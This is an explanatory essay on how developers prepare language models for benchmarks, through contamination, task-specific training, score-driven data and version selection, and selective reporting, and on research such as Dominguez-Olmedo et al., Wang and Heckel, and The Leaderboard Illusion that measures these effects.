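A company can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the test questions. It can train the model on similar exercises, choose the training data that gives the best score, or try many versions and release the one that scores highest. Researchers condemn some of these practices and accept others, but all of them make a high score weaker evidence of general ability. Most also change what the model learns, because they use the benchmark to guide training.

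### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can easily happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions and answers online and developers collect much of the web for pre-training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also describes less obvious routes. A test question may be paraphrased, in which case a filter that searches for identical wording misses it, or a new dataset built from a benchmark may contain the same content in another form.

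Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training stopped, and much worse on later ones. The later questions may have been harder, so this drop is weaker evidence of contamination than a drop on carefully matched questions such as those in GSM1k.

Some developers check their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 tasks for training AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. The paper compares every task with 3,251 items from benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can remove copies of test questions, but it leaves in new terminal tasks, which are still good practice for a terminal benchmark.

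### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into pre-training, and others rewrite ordinary text to look more like the tasks a model will face. Both practices can make a model more useful, but they also make it hard to compare models whose developers prepared them to different degrees.

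The study covered 56 base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. Moving the date by a few months did not affect the findings. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models trained with equal computation, they fitted the formula

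*A* = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*.

- *A* is the model's accuracy and *r* the accuracy of guessing.
- *C* is the computation used in pre-training, and *c* is the point on the logarithmic scale where accuracy begins to rise.
- *α* is how fast accuracy rises after that point.
- *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

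The researchers also recreated the lead by giving task training to copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. They then trained both groups further.

| Comparison at equal computation | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal task training | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
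| Older models with task training over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups after further task training for both | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

Contamination could have produced the original lead too, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. They used HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Researchers usually score these tests by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. By this method, newer and older models did about equally well. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Making the opposite change to MMLU removed most of the newer models' lead on that test.

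Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so this is good evidence that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model to solve problems as well as to present its answers. The older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones already knew.

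The study also supports the view that scale matters. Once models had been prepared equally, the fitted formula accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, almost all of it due to differences in computation. But the apparent progress in getting more out of the same computation shrank about sixfold on MMLU. Newer models still had the practical advantage of being smaller. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched a Llama 2 model with 70 billion that took a similar amount of computation to train.

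### What happened to emergence

Practice also made the jump in MMLU scores appear in much smaller models. Without it, the older models' scores began to rise at about 10^22 arithmetic operations of pre-training, roughly the amount used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly the amount for a model with 410 million parameters. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it.

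This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that, in small models, part of the jump on MMLU comes from learning the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the same metric throughout, and switching to a continuous metric did not remove the jump.

Tests on five other benchmarks and on 36 chat models gave similar results. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how much preparation contributes to the differences between today's leading models.

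### An invented example of two models that swap places

Suppose two models, Birch and Cedar, take a law exam with four options per question. Both models and all the numbers here are invented. Birch's developer trained it on many exam questions, while Cedar's developer used more legal texts but few exams. Let *k* be the share of questions whose answer a model knows, and *f* the chance that it turns this knowledge into a correctly marked option. If it guesses the rest, its expected score is

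score = *kf* + (1 − *kf*) / 4.

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known (*k*) | 60% | 72% |
| Handling of the format before practice (*f*) | 95% | 60% |
| Score before practice | 68% | 57% |
| Handling of the format after equal practice (*f*) | 98% | 98% |
| Score after practice | 69% | 78% |

Birch scores 11 points higher than Cedar before practice but 9 points lower afterward. Birch is the better choice for a customer who needs exam questions answered today, while Cedar is better for one who plans to train the model further for a law firm, because its greater knowledge of law will still be useful once it has learned the format.

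The practice questions must not teach the law itself. If they supplied every fact either model lacked, both models would score about 99%, and the exam would no longer show which one knew more before the practice.

The study compared three model families. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, whose pre-training included question-and-answer data, initially looked clearly better than Llama 2. The Pythia models, which had probably seen very little such data, did no better than guessing. After all three families received the same preparation, they performed about equally well for a given amount of computation, and all improved as computation increased.

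### Equal preparation for reasoning models

To give every model the same preparation, someone must choose the practice data, and that choice can greatly affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points. Some tests, including the AIME competition, have no official practice set.

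Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question by reinforcement learning, which teaches it what an answer should look like. It then attempts each test question 32 times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The model never sees the correct answers to the test questions. To check that the model was not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

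Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several models that other groups had built from it. In the published results, those models beat the original by an average of 27 points. The gap nearly vanished after all the models received the same preparation, so they concluded that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead; it had learned from a stronger model's solutions.

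The conclusion may be too strong. The preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training several of the competing models had received. That training may have taught them something, and the gap could have closed because the training was easy to reproduce. Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recovered performance may also come from contamination, because the model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory.

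Medicine provides a cleaner case, because preparation there shows how much a first attempt can understate a model's ability. Wang and Heckel used a benchmark of hospital cases in which the model chooses a diagnosis after reading all the evidence. Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before preparation, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after. MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. The only new medical information either model received was one worked case and the unlabelled test cases.

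When Wang and Heckel skipped the method's first step, a Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because rewarding the most common answer rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look quite different. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried the method on agents.

Equal preparation made models' rankings on different tests more similar. The correlation between their rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Differences in preparation can therefore hide an ability that two tests both measure, just as spending on many benchmarks at once can make separate skills look like one ability.

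### Practice environments modelled on tests

Reinforcement learning requires developers to choose what a model practises. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described how benchmarks influence those choices.

According to Sutskever, companies have teams that do nothing but produce new training environments. Developers want a model to look good at release, so they ask what training would help with the tests they plan to report. Sutskever thinks they often do this inadvertently. He offered this as an explanation for why models do so well on hard tests yet make strange mistakes at work. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

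Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, although the first may win more competitions. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

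Training inspired by tests can explain the gap only if models also generalise poorly, as Sutskever believes they do. If a model that mastered programming competitions also became good at maintaining software, it wouldn't matter much that its developer had a leaderboard in mind. The experiments on transfer between domains support Sutskever's belief only in part, since training carried over well into some domains and hardly at all into others.

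His account is informed testimony, not a measurement. He prefaced the part about environment teams with "From what I hear", and he runs a company that is betting on new research over further scale. Outsiders can't easily check his account because leading developers rarely publish their environments. But the incentive he describes is real, and public competitions provide a clear example. Programs in them became very good at ARC-AGI-2 after years of practice puzzles.

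### Choosing data and versions by their scores

A benchmark can influence a model even if the training data contains nothing that resembles it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pre-training data through extensive trials on benchmarks. In such trials, a developer trains models on different mixtures and uses the mixture whose model scores best. If the benchmarks contain a lot of mathematics and no poetry, this process favours mathematical text over poetry, although nobody has decided that poetry is unimportant.

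Developers can select finished models in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and reveal only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

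Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose each version's rating is typically off by 10 points at random. The highest of three ratings is then about 8 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

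Frequent participants also collect more data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available parameters received 29.7% combined. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model with and without it. The model won 49.9% of its contests on ArenaHard when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, compared with 23.5% with none.

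ArenaHard draws on the same kind of prompts, so the experiment shows better performance on Arena-like requests but gives little evidence about other tasks. The prompts come from real people, though, and a model that answers them better may please its users. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site and had asked the organisers why its model appeared less often than its rivals'. The researchers disclosed this, and much of their evidence comes from public records.

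Training on many benchmarks at once takes more effort than training on one, and the amount depends on how a leaderboard combines scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) took every model on two leaderboards and calculated how many parts of the benchmark a developer would have to train on to put that model first. The table gives the median.

| Leaderboard | Ranking by average score | Ranking by average share of rivals beaten |
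|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects | 44.5 subjects |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks | 22 tasks |

With an ordinary average, a huge gain in a few subjects can make up for mediocre results in the rest. Counting how many rivals a model beats in each subject limits this, because once it beats them all, a larger lead adds nothing to its score. The calculation assumes no transfer, meaning that training on one subject leaves the others unchanged. If training on some subjects also improved results in others, a developer could reach the top by training on fewer subjects.

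### Choosing which scores to publish

Selective reporting can make a model look better without any extra training. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on ten by chance. If each developer publishes only its ten wins, both announcements are accurate and both models appear to lead. Mitchell notes that companies' announcements usually feature the benchmarks where the new system beats its competitors. *GardenBench* (2026) adds that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported, though different test settings could explain some of these gaps.

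A missing benchmark score is poor evidence that a model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the benchmarks on which Indian models had their strongest results. The best models have nearly saturated both tests, which is a good reason to drop them. Developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

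Benchmarks that several companies report are especially influential. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the headline results from five developers' reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and audited the benchmarks that at least two of them used. It assumes that developers who independently choose the same benchmark consider it important evidence of ability, but their choices may not be independent. A company that wants customers to compare its model with a rival's has to report the tests its rival reported, which gives it a reason to train for them.

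Selective reporting can also affect combined benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, leaves out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark because they would make the estimates misleading. This protects the index from a system that is good only at SWE-bench Verified, but less so from a model whose developer has prepared it for all the popular benchmarks.

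### What test-shaped data does to a model

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that preparing a model for tests makes the rest of its learning worse, rather than only adding skills. In *Benchmark Shadows*, they use the term "benchmark shadow" for an improvement on targeted tests without a similar improvement elsewhere.

They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens each, and altered only the first half of the data. In one version, they kept a random tenth of the samples and repeated each ten times. In another, a larger model rewrote the text with more common words and more standard sentences, and converted programs written in several languages into a single language. The second half of training used the normal, varied data. One comparison model trained on varied data throughout, and another used the same data but a different learning rate,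 which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

Zou and colleagues then measured how strongly a few patterns dominate each block of parameters, and counted the blocks whose values fell within a range that researchers associate with good training.

| Training | Blocks in the healthy range at the end |
|---|---|
| Varied data | 78.6% |
| Varied data, different learning rate | 61.2% |
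| Repeated samples first, then varied data | 81.3% |
| Simplified text first, then varied data | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition, but that early training on simplified text has a lasting effect. On this measure that effect is only 1.4 points, far smaller than the effect of changing the learning rate. They rely more on evidence from particular layers, where the model trained on simplified text remained visibly different. These measurements describe a model's parameters, and a difference in parameters doesn't necessarily make the model worse at anything. The altered datasets also contained no real benchmark exercises, and only imitated two likely side effects of preparing for tests, repetition and loss of variety.

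Zou and colleagues also compared publicly available models that work with images and text, each with about 4 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | AndesVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 73.7 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| MathVision | 51.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 53.2 | 53.5 | 37.6 |

AndesVL matches Qwen3-VL on one visual mathematics test but scores about half as high on another. A benchmark shadow would produce a pattern like this, but the models also differ in their data, design and training methods, and Zou and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. The evidence gives developers a reason to test for the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

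### Whether enough targets add up to generality

In reply to Sutskever, Patel suggested that if training for one test produces a narrow skill, training for thousands might produce something close to a general one. If winning programming competitions doesn't give a model good judgement about software, a developer can add environments that reward such judgement. He also suggested that pre-training might resemble the 10,000 hours of practice, except that the exercises are already available on the web. On this view, foundation models became general by training on an enormous number of tasks, and training in carefully chosen environments continues the same process.

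This may be enough for a user. Someone who wants a tax return checked doesn't care whether the model learned from similar returns or worked out the rules for itself. But Patel also described a different aim, which is to find a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. If skills don't transfer, developers must keep building exercises for every new kind of work, and models will remain weak at work that has no exercises.

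An experiment could test whether training on more kinds of task builds a general ability or only teaches the model those particular kinds. A developer would set aside some kinds of task, then train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds, using the same total amount of training each time. Scores on the tasks set aside should rise with the number of kinds if the training builds a general ability, and otherwise stay about the same. The tasks set aside would have to be unlike all the others, because a larger collection is more likely to include something similar by chance.

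Outsiders can't run this experiment on a leading model, but they can test the model on tasks its developer didn't expect. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam in which even the types of task stay secret until developers have submitted a fixed version of their model. The organisers would run every model with the same software, then publish the tasks and scoring code so that others could check the results. Each developer could enter only one version, so it couldn't try many and keep the best.

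Such an exam would make it hard to prepare for particular tests, but with enough training environments, some would resemble the secret tasks even if developers hadn't planned it. Once the tasks were public, developers could search their training data for the closest matches and report how scores changed with similarity. If scores fell steeply on the tasks least like the training data, that would suggest the model had depended on training that covered similar tasks. A small drop would suggest that what it learned transfers to new ones.

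The organisers could also borrow the idea of equal preparation and count how many practice examples each model needed to reach a given score on a new task. This would come close to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it. If a model needed ten examples and its predecessor needed ten thousand, and neither had trained on anything similar, the newer model would have learned more from the extra environments than how to do the tasks in them.
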